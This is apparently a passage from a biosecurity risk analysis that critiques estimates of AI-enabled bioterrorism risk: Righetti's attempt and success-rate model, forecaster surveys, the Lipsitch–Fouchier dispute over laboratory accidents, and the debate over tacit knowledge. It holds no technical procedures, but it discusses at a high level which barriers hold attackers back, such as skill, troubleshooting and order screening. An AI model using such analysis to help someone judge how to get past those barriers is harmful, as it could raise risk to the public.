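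Correlation alone probably does not explain the 200-fold gap between quartiles in FRI's panel. Quartiles lie much closer together than the ends of a 90% interval. If disagreement about each of the five inputs were as wide as Righetti's intervals for biology PhDs, the quartiles would be 11-fold apart if opinions on the inputs were independent and about 110-fold apart if they were perfectly correlated (own arithmetic). The rest of the gap must come from wider disagreement about single inputs, or from things outside his model, such as accidents and attacks by states.

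Correlation between the three groups also affects the range of their total. For biology PhDs alone, the interval for the yearly chance of an attack runs from 0.02% to 6%, a factor of 300. For all three groups together, it runs from 0.1% to 8%, a factor of 80. The combined factor is smaller because the total is very low only if all three groups are at their lowest values at once. But if few biologists want to start an epidemic, the same is probably true of engineers. A model that included this correlation would give a wider combined range.

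Correlation between the stages themselves can bias the estimate as well as widen its range. In a hypothetical group, 10% of people are skilled and have a 50% chance of passing each of two stages, while everyone else has a 1% chance at each. The average chance of passing either stage is 5.9%. Multiplying the averages gives 0.35%, but 2.5% of the group actually pass both, about seven times as many (own arithmetic). The product is too low because most people who pass the first stage are skilled, and they have a 50% chance of passing the second.

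Several reviewers raised this point about laboratory and operational success. In response, Righetti argued for raising the chance that a novice who succeeds in the laboratory also succeeds operationally from about 20% to 50%, but his tables still show 26%. Using 50% for both of the less skilled groups would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 0.19% (own arithmetic). The change is small because most of the baseline risk comes from PhDs.

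Multiplying the average success rate by the attempt rate can also overstate the risk, if the people who want to carry out an attack are less competent than others with the same education. Righetti cites research that found many lone attackers are incompetent and make operational mistakes. But some of his interviewees thought expertise makes an attempt more likely, because an expert knows that an attack is possible and has a better chance of success. He allows for this by giving PhDs a higher attempt rate, but he doesn't model the link between expertise and attempts within each group.

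### The dispute over laboratory accidents

Biologists had a similar argument a decade earlier about studies that made influenza viruses spread between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in influenza research. Critics feared that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for such work.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and offered an illustrative calculation. US high-containment laboratories recorded four accidental infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They multiplied this by a 5% to 60% chance that such an infection would spread widely, to get a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. Records from a US research institute showed about one infection per 100 full-time worker-years,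 and the same multiplication gave a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year.

To estimate deaths, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They reported 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but the lowest inputs give about 17 million (own arithmetic). The 2 million is probably an error, because their final range of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year is consistent with 17 million.

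The virologist Ron Fouchier, who did this kind of research at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He used the same formula and some of the same records, but adjusted them for the precautions in his own laboratory. He concluded that an infection followed by any onward spread would happen there far less often than once in 33 billion years. For a laboratory with ten workers, that rate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for a pandemic (own arithmetic).

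No single adjustment was nearly that large. The table lists the adjustments with the objections Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) raised in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*. The first two reductions are this report's own calculations.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Reduction in risk | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four recorded infections involved a virus | At least 4-fold | Having seen no cases, one can rule out only rates above about 3 in 2,044, and laboratories under-report infections |
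| Count people with access, not laboratories | About 3-fold | Some people with access spend little time in the laboratory |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10-fold | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | About 3-fold | The accident record already includes many vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5-fold | Someone has to notice the exposure |
| Infected staff give off less virus | 100-fold | 5- to 8-fold is more likely, even if the drugs and vaccine work |
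| Quarantine | 100-fold | No data support the number, and someone has to notice the exposure |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not humans | 2-fold | The studies were meant to show which viruses threaten humans |

The estimates differ about 2,000-fold on the chance of an infection and 20,000-fold on the chance that it spreads (own arithmetic). Every adjustment lowers the risk, so their product is extreme. Fouchier called his figures conservative and admitted that nobody had measured how well the individual safety measures worked. He also considered the assumed infection and death rates in a pandemic unrealistic, but gave no alternative numbers.

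The first objection in the table shows that accident records do little to resolve the disagreement. If the true rate of virus infections were 3 in 2,044 laboratory-years, it would be 0.15%, barely below the 0.2% in the original calculation. Both sides had these records, which are more direct evidence than anyone has about attempts at biological terrorism. Their estimates still differed much more than those of FRI's respondents, because most of the gap came from adjustments for which they had little or no data.

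Fouchier's precautions are also linked, because the drugs and the quarantine both depend on someone noticing that a worker has been exposed. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed (an invented figure), neither measure helps in those cases. Together they then lower the risk slightly less than tenfold, rather than the 500-fold obtained by multiplying the 5-fold and 100-fold reductions (own arithmetic). Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff moved dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was safe. The people exposed in such an accident may work in another laboratory, without the vaccine and with no reason to suspect that they need treatment or quarantine.

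## How many people would attempt a biological attack?

The number of attempts in a year depends on how many people have the education and money to try, and what share of them would do so. People often merge these two quantities. Righetti could estimate the first mostly from public statistics. The second, the attempt rate, is the largest source of uncertainty in his estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic. His methods for estimating the attempt rate give results from 0.00002 to 100 attempts per million people a year.

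### People who could try

Righetti starts from US degree statistics. About 2,600 people a year earn a doctorate in laboratory biology. He multiplies this by 16, rather than by the 45 years of graduates in the working-age population, because these degrees used to be rarer and older ones may have taught less relevant skills. He assumes 60% of the holders could afford the equipment and the world has 3.5 times as many of them as the United States. That gives about 87,000 people worldwide (own arithmetic). He rounds this to 100,000, then settles on 150,000 after checking private sources.

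The same steps give about 13 million science graduates and about 190 million other people (own arithmetic). His model has 20 million science graduates. The least certain step is the share who could pay, which he puts between 20% and 85% for PhDs. Even so, his final ranges span only a factor of ten for PhDs and a factor of four for the other two groups.

The estimated attempt rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Someone may say in a survey that a pandemic would be good, or even be willing to press a button to start one, without ever taking a practical step. Righetti counts only people who put in at least a month of serious effort in a given year. He expects about 32% of them to continue for three months and 8% for a year. Requiring a full year of effort would therefore make the estimate about twelve times lower, even with the same assumptions about how people behave.

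### Four kinds of evidence

Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed thought the wish to start an epidemic was exceptionally rare, but there is only indirect evidence of how rare it is. For comparison, the US has 50 to 80 murders per million people a year.

| Evidence | Attempts per million people a year | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past chemical and biological plots | About 0.01 | Some people who sought other weapons would have sought an epidemic | Very few cases, and many plots go unrecorded |
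| Plots to kill US presidents | About 0.1 as published, about 0.0025 when recalculated | The two crimes are about equally rare | Different motive, target and preparation |
| Holders of extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Extremists of all kinds act on their beliefs about equally often | Leaves out people without an ideology |
| Surveyed forecasters | Up to 100 | People can judge very small proportions | Some answers imply thousands of attempts a year |

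The first figure comes from a database of terrorist plots, which lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins. About half of these people seem to have had degrees. Dividing 6.5 cases by 21 million science graduates over 30 years gives 0.01 per million graduates a year. Hardly any of these plots involved a disease that could cause an epidemic, so some of the plotters would never have wanted to cause one. Righetti assumes that plots missing from the database roughly offset this overcount. The researcher Rose Hadshar estimated the rate more directly by judging, case by case, which past groups would have pursued a pandemic agent if modern biology had made it feasible. She arrived at about 2.5 cases between 1970 and 2024, or 0.002 per million a year.

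Righetti's published figure based on assassination plots is about 40 times too high. In the main text, he reports 32 plots against US presidents per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. In the appendix, he counts the same 32 plots since the Second World War among an average of 175 million adults and gets one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix is right, since 175 million adults over almost 80 years is about 14 billion person-years (own arithmetic).

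The correction matters because the model gives science graduates a rate of 0.03 per million, which is between the uncorrected historical figures of 0.01 and 0.1 but above both corrected ones. Righetti also considers epidemic terrorism more than ten times rarer than public mass shootings. The United States had 158 such shootings between 1976 and 2018, or 0.015 per million adults a year, so the rate for epidemic terrorism would be below 0.0015 (own arithmetic). A shooting also takes much less preparation than an attack that requires a month of laboratory work.

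His appendix gives an overall best guess of one attempt per billion people a year, or 0.001 per million, with a range from 0.0002 to 0.02 per million. That best guess is a thirtieth of the model's rate for science graduates. Dividing all three groups' rates by thirty would cut the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 0.005%. Leaving the PhD rate unchanged and dividing only the other two would cut it only to 0.12% (own arithmetic). The result therefore depends most on the rate for PhDs, which has the least historical evidence behind it.

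The belief-based method starts with the number of people whose views could, in an extreme form, justify causing an epidemic. Righetti considers apocalyptic groups, people who hate humanity, and radical environmentalists who want a much smaller population. He puts them at 0.05% to 0.5% of working-age Americans and assumes that 2% to 8% of those hold the extreme version. He estimates that between one in 600,000 and one in 6,000 of these extremists would act violently in a given year, based on jihadist and far-right violence in the United States and environmental civil disobedience in Britain. He then assumes that 10% to 50% of those who act would try to cause an epidemic. The median result is one attempt in the United States every ten years, or about 0.0005 per million people a year.

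The group sizes are based partly on the membership of online forums, where many people may not be serious. The method also leaves out anyone with a personal motive, so Righetti treats the result as a lower bound. For example, the FBI suspected Bruce Ivins, a government anthrax researcher, of sending the 2001 anthrax letters, and one proposed motive is that he wanted support for his vaccine research.

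Righetti treats the forecasters' answers as an upper bound. In its 2025 study, FRI asked experts and superforecasters what share of each group would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon. Their answers ranged from about 1 to 100 per million for biology PhDs and from 0.01 to 100 per million for science graduates. At 100 per million, 2,000 science graduates would try every year, and with Righetti's success rates about five would be able to carry out an attack (own arithmetic). The public record shows nothing on that scale. The forecasters may be more reliable on how the groups compare. They thought PhDs were far more likely to try than anyone else, and Righetti's model has the same ordering but a smaller difference, a factor of ten.

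These rates also describe different populations. The assassination rate is per American adult, and the rate from past plots is per science graduate worldwide. Applying either to biology PhDs requires assuming that years of laboratory training don't affect whether someone wants to start an epidemic, or using a correction that nobody has measured.

### Attempts that leave no record

All the historical methods depend on knowing how many people tried. Public sources list about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Ricin is a poison that does not spread from person to person. Some specialists told Righetti they felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over thirty times the public figure.

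Records probably miss some attempts. State and local authorities have no duty to report ideologically motivated crimes that they handle themselves, and the police may prefer not to publicise a case. Someone who gives up after six weeks has made an attempt under Righetti's definition, but may never come to anyone's attention.

A thirtyfold correction to the count of past biological plots would raise the rate from 0.01 to 0.3 per million, the rate Righetti gives for PhDs (own arithmetic). But a correction based on ricin cases may not apply to attempts to start an epidemic. Police who discovered such an attempt would take it more seriously than an amateur with a poison, and might also have more reason to keep it secret. The figure of ten a year is also an impression that outsiders cannot check. Righetti thinks government agencies with access to private records could reduce the uncertainty more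 easily than academics.

The ricin figures also provide a rough check on his other rates. The specialists' estimate that ten people a year try to use ricin, among some 250 million American adults, gives an annual rate of 0.04 per million (own arithmetic). His rate for science graduates trying to start epidemics is almost as high, at 0.03 per million. That seems high, since starting an epidemic is harder than using ricin and far fewer people are likely to want to do it.

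Even a complete count would go out of date. Righetti cites figures showing that jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and that people inspired by a movement but without links to any group carried out half of them. Extremists react to events and copy one another, so a thirty-year average may fit neither the quiet years nor the bad ones.

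### Is intent fixed?

A low historical rate of attempts can mean that almost nobody wants to start an epidemic, or that people who might want to don't try because they expect to fail. Both explanations fit the record equally well, but they lead to different forecasts if carrying out an attack becomes easier.

If a small, fixed share of people want to cause a catastrophe whatever their chances of success, the danger grows with the number of people able to cause one. Toby Ord made this argument in an interview quoted in *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of posts critical of high estimates of existential risk. He said that as technology spreads, the pool of people that could include someone with omnicidal tendencies becomes thousands or millions of times larger. Suppose one person in 100 million has such a motive. A pool of 20,000 capable people then has a 0.02% chance of including at least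 one, and a pool of 20 million has an 18% chance (own arithmetic).

If intent responds to feasibility, a larger share of people will attempt an attack as attacks become easier. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and argues that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. Righetti reasons that someone who expects a project to take a year and have a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects it to take three months and have a 20% chance.

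The choice between these assumptions can change the estimate by an order of magnitude. If the chance of success rises tenfold, there are ten times as many successful attacks when the attempt rate stays the same, and a hundred times as many when the attempt rate rises in proportion (own arithmetic). Righetti's model falls between the two but is much closer to a constant attempt rate, since he only doubles the rate for the less skilled groups when AI makes success more likely.

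The main argument against expecting many more attempts as biological weapons become easier to make is that attackers have easier weapons. Even if an epidemic weapon became much easier to make, it could still be harder to make than a bomb. Most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as possible, and a bombing or an assassination may bring them more attention for less work. A contagious disease could also kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person. Research that Righetti cites finds that lone attackers usually choose simpler plots than groups do.

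People who expect more attempts point out that a lone attacker has fewer allies to protect than a group does. Some online communities openly discuss using pathogens and accept that many bystanders would die. The novelty of a biological attack might attract someone, and one widely reported attempt could inspire others. Some of Righetti's sources suggest that Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent mail bombs in the United States for 17 years, might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been accessible to him.

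Historical cases are mixed on whether difficulty deters attempts. Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to make biological agents and then turned to the nerve agent sarin, which suggests that difficulty affects the choice of weapon, although the group tried the harder method first. Al-Qaeda's leaders initially doubted the plan for the attacks of 11 September 2001 because of its scale and complexity, but later carried it out. Covid-19 showed how much damage a virus can do, yet it does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or Islamic State. This is some evidence that publicity alone does not lead to attempts. It is little evidence about whether more people would try if biological weapons were easier to build, because the pandemic did not make them easier to build.

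### Attackers who react

Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that analysts shouldn't assign a probability to an attack the way they would to an earthquake or a failed valve. Attackers investigate their options before choosing, so the probability depends on what the attacker knows, which the analyst usually doesn't. Brown and Cox were writing about the US Department of Homeland Security, which multiplied the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences. The GovAI model has the same structure.

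In one example, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the plans, or split the defences and reduce them to 200,000 whichever plan is used. A standard analysis predicts that the attacker will choose plan B, so the defender protects only against that. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that he learns it would fail and switches to A. Defending only against B then helps in just the 60% of cases where B would work, and saves 540,000 lives on average. Splitting the defences saves 576,000, even though the defender's estimates of the two plans were correct.

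If the attacker can investigate both plans, the chance that he attacks at all falls to 72%, because in the other 28% of cases he learns that neither would work. Better information can therefore deter people as well as help them, so intent doesn't simply rise with access to knowledge.

In another of their examples, a patient attacker waits until success is likely, while an impatient one goes ahead at poor odds. The patient attacker will make fewer attempts and succeed more often, so the attempt rate and the success rate both depend on the decision about when to attack. An analyst using a decomposition model who estimates the two rates separately, from different evidence, could combine the impatient attacker's attempt rate with the patient attacker's success rate and get a result that describes neither.

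Historical success rates can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox describe a hypothetical record in which 46% of type A attacks and 11% of type B attacks succeeded. Elite attackers carried out nearly all the successful A attacks, and ordinary members carried out nearly all the B attacks. Within each group, type B was about twice as likely to succeed as type A. A defender who looked only at the totals would protect against the wrong type and could push attackers towards the more effective one. The low success rate of past biological plots could reflect the kind of people who chose biology.

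This criticism is stronger against predictions of which method or target an attacker will choose than against an attempt rate for a whole population. Murder rates are fairly predictable, even though every murderer makes a choice, because they combine thousands of separate decisions. Attempts at epidemic terrorism are too rare to average in this way, and the few potential perpetrators may all react to the same news. An attempt rate can therefore describe roughly how rare these attempts have been, but it is a poor guide to what happens after a change that potential attackers notice.

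Brown and Cox argue in a follow-up that better experts would not solve this, because asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be worse than useless when the terrorists know things the analysts do not. They recommend choosing defences that limit the worst expected loss across all the probabilities that could be true. A government could then adopt a safeguard that is worth its cost at both 0.001 and 0.3 attempts per million without deciding which rate is right. It would still need some idea of the rate to judge a safeguard that is worth its cost only at the higher one.

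### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

A rate per million people suits lone attackers, because millions of people might become one. Governments and organised groups are few and have far greater resources. Righetti limits his lone actors to a budget of $1 million. He cites estimates that Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction and that the Soviet Union spent about $35 billion on biological weapons.

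Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, put all of these actors on a single scale of power. In their model, power follows a power-law distribution, with many weak actors and very few strong ones. Causing a biological event requires completing a chain of independent steps. An actor's chance of completing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from near zero for the weakest actors to near certainty for the strongest.

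Under these assumptions, *Who Should We Fear More* finds that the likeliest source of an event is a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the likelier source. In a simplified version (own arithmetic), suppose a million weak actors each have a 10% chance of completing any step, and ten strong actors each have a 90% chance. With six steps, about one weak actor and five strong ones would succeed. With four steps, about 100 weak actors and 6.6 strong ones would. Removing two steps makes each weak actor a hundred times more likely to succeed, but helps strong actors much less because they would probably have completed those steps anyway.

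The example assumes that all actors try equally often. If strong actors were a hundred times less likely to try, weak actors would be the more likely source of an attack even with six steps. A reader who thinks states have little use for an uncontrollable weapon can therefore accept the model's mathematics and still worry mainly about individuals.

Montague (2023), replying to the paper, says it argues that weak actors as a group pose most of the danger. In the model, this is true only when the chain is short. Montague also discusses the paper's own caveat that one step much harder than the rest could change which actors pose the greatest threat. If only a well-funded team could complete that step, a million amateurs would add almost nothing to the risk, however easy the other steps became.

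Models of lone actors and models of a few powerful actors leave out different people. Righetti's lone-actor model omits states, groups of more than five people and accidents. It also sorts people by their own education, although a group can recruit members who have the skills its leaders lack. A model based on known state programmes and terrorist organisations would miss isolated individuals with no history of extremism. Ivins fits neither type of model well. Righetti counts him as a lone actor because he did not act for a state or a terrorist organisation, but he had the training and laboratory of a government programme.

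## How much does laboratory work hold attackers back?

Hardly anyone who might want to start an epidemic has Bruce Ivins's training or laboratory, so estimates of AI-enabled biological risk depend on how far people can get without them. The specialists Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about this. Some thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to recreate a known virus outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could do it with online resources and courses.

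### The case for a high barrier

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, studied the American and Soviet weapons programmes and the smaller efforts of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. She found that intangible factors, such as how people share skills and how managers organise the work, held back all of them. Secret programmes suffered most, because secrecy restricts who can learn from whom. For her 2014 book with the same main title, she also interviewed veterans of the American and Soviet programmes.

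In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she retells one of her main examples, in which a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had to produce an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute had designed. The plant received samples and extensive protocols but took five years to make the weapon. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them. They also needed three years of experiments to adapt the process to their own site, and the result differed from the original.

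Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that tacit knowledge includes more than unwritten tips. Some of it is personal, and a skilled worker may not know they have it. Some is spread across a team, with no member knowing all of it, and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. A lone attacker can't have all these kinds of knowledge. A chatbot's instructions are still only text, and a novice may not know enough to notice when they are wrong.

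This evidence is detailed but old, since the Soviet and South African programmes and Aum's biological work had all ended by the mid-1990s. Some of it concerns industrial production, which Righetti's lone-actor scenario does not require. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responds that turning an agent into a weapon takes further stages, each of which needs different skills and can ruin the material.

Vogel (2006), in *Bioweapons proliferation*, also studied tacit knowledge but argued that existing accounts of it were insufficient for analysts to judge a threat. Biology may be an especially difficult case because its techniques keep advancing and spreading. Righetti also cites Vogel on Soviet laboratories that deliberately withheld information about anthrax from one another, probably because they were competing. Some Soviet failures may therefore have happened because colleagues withheld information they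 could have written down, rather than because the necessary skills could not be put into words.

### The case for a low or falling barrier

According to Righetti, a 2018 US National Academies report on biodefence and synthetic biology concluded that one person with fairly common laboratory skills and basic equipment could produce many known viruses. It added that some actors might struggle to make and test a fully virulent one. The report mentioned a research institute that had produced a viable stock of a virus within three days of learning its genetic sequence, but acknowledged that few actors have that institute's resources. The example is therefore better evidence of how fast experts can work than of what novices can do.

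The biologist Kevin Esvelt told the US Congress in 2022 that many scientists, engineers and technicians already had the skills to obtain infectious viruses. He suggested that more than one in 20 people with doctorates in the life sciences might succeed. The virologist Angela Rasmussen replied that there are thousands of virologists but far fewer with these skills, and that she had spent half her doctorate on one such task. Both relied on professional experience, without data on how often people succeed.

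Both sides use Esvelt's testimony. Peppin and colleagues cite it, along with earlier work by Righetti, for an estimate that only 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They treat this estimate as evidence of a high barrier. Righetti's later model implies that about 330,000 people could succeed in a working laboratory, of whom 30,000 are biology PhDs and 300,000 are from the two less skilled groups (own arithmetic). This figure is eleven times higher because the model assumes that a very small share of a very large population could succeed.

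*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by the policy research organisation RAND, argues that safety assessments of AI models underestimate the risk because they wrongly assume biological weapons require tacit knowledge. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build the bomb he used in 2011. The paper also discusses past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses.

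The Norwegian case shows that a determined individual can sometimes make difficult procedures work. But it involved chemicals, which are easier to keep stable than living material, and one success doesn't show how often such attempts succeed, because it leaves out everyone who tried and failed. The documentation efforts are more relevant, because a step that someone can fully describe does not depend on tacit knowledge. However, the Stepnogorsk plant also had extensive documents, and they were not enough.

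Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, partly support each side. They argue that discussions of bioterrorism often neglect tacit knowledge, but also that information and communications technology has partly eroded it. Their paper predates chatbots, but Righetti describes a more recent case in which virologists wrote questions they expected to be obscure to outsiders, and AI systems in 2024 answered them well. Some of what specialists regarded as insider knowledge was apparently available in writing.

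The two sides also define tacit knowledge differently. Brent and McKelvey use it to mean hands-on skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also includes the habits of teams and organisations, which a person working alone could not learn. A chatbot could supply tips that are usually left unwritten if enough of them appeared in its training data, but it could less easily supply the judgement needed to adapt a procedure to a new laboratory. Evidence that chatbots answer specialist questions well therefore does more to weaken the argument that a lack of tips holds attackers back than the argument that a lack of judgement does.

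Neither side has recent data on how often people without training succeed at the whole task. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, warns both that impressive answers from an AI model may not lead to results in a laboratory and that today's obstacles may not last.

### From arguments to percentages

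A few researchers have estimated the chance of success in the laboratory, but their estimates do not account for police intervention or the other practical problems of working in secret.

| Estimate | Less skilled people | More skilled people |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, panel of 12 experts | Novices: 0–5% | Highly skilled people: 55–75% |
| FRI survey, as processed by Righetti | Science graduates: about 1% | Biology PhDs: about 11% |
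| Righetti, from error rates in other fields | Science graduates: about 0.02% | Biology PhDs: about 13% |
| Righetti, own values | Science graduates: 1% (0.1% to 4%) | Biology PhDs: 20% (5% to 50%) |

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published its panel's estimate in 2024. The panel described the novices' chance as remote, so 0–5% is probably what that word means in numbers, not a range around a calculated value. All the other figures for less skilled people fall within 0–5%, though they differ by a factor of 50.

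For skilled people, the panel's range is five to seven times the FRI figure. Part of this gap may arise because the two estimates cover different groups of people. Someone can have a doctorate in laboratory biology without having worked with viruses, while "highly skilled" may refer only to people with the relevant experience. The FRI figure is also an average that includes people who soon give up, and the panel may have had someone more persistent in mind. The middle half of the answers to FRI's questions spanned several orders of magnitude, so the medians of 1% and 11% don't represent a consensus.

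These differences change the baseline risk in Righetti's model by only a factor of about two to four when the other inputs stay fixed. The yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.10% if biology PhDs have an 11% chance of success in the laboratory, and 0.42% if they have a 65% chance. Raising science graduates' chance of success 250-fold, from 0.02% to 5%, increases the yearly chance of an epidemic only from 0.12% to 0.28% (own arithmetic).

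### Most people give up

A person's chance of success depends on how long they keep trying. Righetti assumes that after the first month, the number of people still working halves each time the elapsed time doubles, so a third of those working at one month remain at three months, a sixth at six months and a twelfth at a year.

FRI's respondents gave median estimates of a science graduate's chance of success of 0.8% after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. The next table applies these figures to 1,200 science graduates who put in at least a month, assuming that nobody succeeds in less than three months (own arithmetic).

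| How long they continue | People | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than three months | 800 | 0% | 0 |
| Three to six months | 200 | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| Six to twelve months | 100 | 3.5% | 3.5 |
| A year or more | 100 | 7% | 7 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1.0% | 12.1 |

The 100 people who continue for at least a year make up a twelfth of the group but 58% of the successes. People who continue for at least six months account for 87%. Righetti's own calculation gives 63% and 85% for these two shares. One of his interviewees, who had a background in synthetic biology, thought most people would need nine to twelve months just to learn the skills, and only about one person in ten would still be trying by then.

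The evidence on perseverance is thin. Rose Hadshar, who also compiled cases for Righetti's attempt rate, estimated how long past plots lasted. At least 3 of 13 plots involving chemical, biological or similar weapons lasted a year, compared with at least 1 of 14 lone-attacker plots, which mostly involved explosives. Many of these plots ended in an arrest, so the plotters might otherwise have continued for longer. But databases miss most people who give up early, so recorded plotters are more persistent than typical ones. Righetti also looked at a study of New Year's resolutions, in which about half of people said they were still keeping theirs after a year. He treats that share as an upper bound.

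He puts the share who continue through each doubling of time at about 35% to 70%. With the same survey figures, a science graduate's overall chance of success would be 0.4% at the low end and 2.6% at the high end (own arithmetic). Two people who agree on how difficult the biology is could therefore still differ more than sixfold on how many novices would succeed.

The effect of faster learning also depends on how long people persevere. If people could achieve in three months what now takes a year, each of the 400 who last three months would have a 7% chance of success, and there would be 28 successes instead of 12 (own arithmetic). Most of the additional successes would come from people who now give up within a year. Righetti thinks an AI system would have a large effect only if it helped people who stop after three to six months, because few novices stay longer.

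The calculation assumes that persistent people are no more able than the rest. But people who make progress are more likely to continue, and those who know they are talented may be more willing to start. Righetti assumes the same perseverance for all three groups, though he notes that biology PhDs might try more often because they expect to succeed.

### Fourteen steps

The third row of the table of estimates comes from treating laboratory work as a chain of steps. In one version, Righetti assumes 14 difficult steps and takes a failure rate of 3% from studies of surgical complications. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them is 0.97¹⁴, or 65%. He considers this too optimistic. A standard method for estimating human error gives a failure rate of 16% for complex tasks, which reduces the chance of success to 9%, about a seventh of the first estimate.

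Righetti warns that treating the steps as independent makes the result too low. A surgeon who has completed ten operations without a complication is probably better than average, and so has a better than average chance of avoiding one in the eleventh. Laboratory skill likewise carries over from one step to the next.

Differences in ability matter most for novices. Suppose the average novice has a 50% chance of completing each of 14 steps. If everyone has the same ability and the steps are independent, about one novice in 16,000 (0.006%) completes them all. Suppose instead that one novice in 20 is talented and has a 95% chance at each step, while the rest have about 48%. The average for a single step is still 50%, but 2.4% of novices now complete all 14, 400 times as many, and nearly all of them are talented (own arithmetic). Some of Righetti's interviewees said that novices vary greatly in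 talent and that some learn quickly.

Estimates of about 0.02% and about 1% can reflect the same view of how hard each step is for an average person. The difference may come from assumptions about how much people vary in skill. That variation would be hard to measure in a test of a few dozen volunteers if only one person in 20 is talented.

Simply multiplying the chances of success at each step also leaves out repeated attempts. A person with a 50% chance at each step and three tries at each has an 87.5% chance of passing any one step and a 15% chance of passing all 14 (own arithmetic). These odds apply only if the person notices each failure when it happens. If they can't detect a failure until the end, they have to repeat the whole chain, and even a thousand complete attempts would give them only about a 6% chance of success (own arithmetic).

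The dispute over tacit knowledge is partly about which of these situations is more realistic. Righetti says that troubleshooting requires noticing that something has gone wrong, working out the cause and knowing what to change. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that novices cannot evaluate an AI system's advice, they would often fail at this. Brent and McKelvey's position is easier to defend if written guidance can teach people to recognise their mistakes early.

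### Removing one barrier

The effect of a new technology depends on whether it removes the main obstacle or one of many. In the 14-step example with a 50% chance at each step, making one step certain doubles the chance of completing them all, from 0.006% to 0.012%, but the novice would still almost certainly fail. If one step had a 1% chance and the other 13 had a 95% chance each, making the 1% step certain would raise the overall chance from about 0.5% to 51% (own arithmetic).

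Many of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that attackers face several imperfect layers of defence, and that no single layer blocks every attempt or would make success certain if removed. Removing one layer could matter more if another were already gone, because the effects multiply.

The effects of several barriers multiply only if the barriers stop people independently of one another. Suppose three barriers each stop 90% of people. If they are independent, one person in a thousand passes all three, and removing one barrier raises that to one in a hundred. If all three stop the same 90%, one person in ten passes with or without the third barrier (own arithmetic). A training tool that helps people past one barrier changes very little if they would still fail at another.

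Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that since the 1980s people have predicted that one new technology after another would make biological weapons accessible to untrained groups. She thinks these predictions focused on one stage of making a weapon and ignored the work of fitting the stages together. But the lack of successful attacks is only weak evidence that biology remained hard, because very few people have tried. A tool can also make a step much easier before anyone has used it for an attack.

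### Success outside a study

An attacker who succeeds in the laboratory also has to succeed operationally, but many of Righetti's interviewees thought the practical problems of working in secret were much easier than the biology.

Records of other crimes suggest a wide range of success rates. One database lists 581 attempts by violent groups and individuals to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 45% succeeded. Of the 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents, 10 (21%) succeeded. Both rates may be too high because failed attempts are less likely to become public. However, some of the other materials may be more closely monitored than biological equipment, which would lower the 45% figure. In a collection of 23 sophisticated thefts, 18 (78%) succeeded, but these were notable cases and the thieves had more resources.

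FRI's median expert gave a lower estimate, that only 10% of science graduates could obtain the necessary genetic material even if screening of orders was not mandatory. Righetti treats this as a lower bound for graduates who had already succeeded in the laboratory, because the question covered science graduates in general.

The values in his tables imply that about 10 of every 1,000 science graduates who try would succeed in the laboratory, and that two or three of those would also succeed operationally. For biology PhDs, the numbers are 200 and 130 (own arithmetic). Counting only laboratory success would therefore overstate operational success about fourfold for science graduates and by about half for PhDs.

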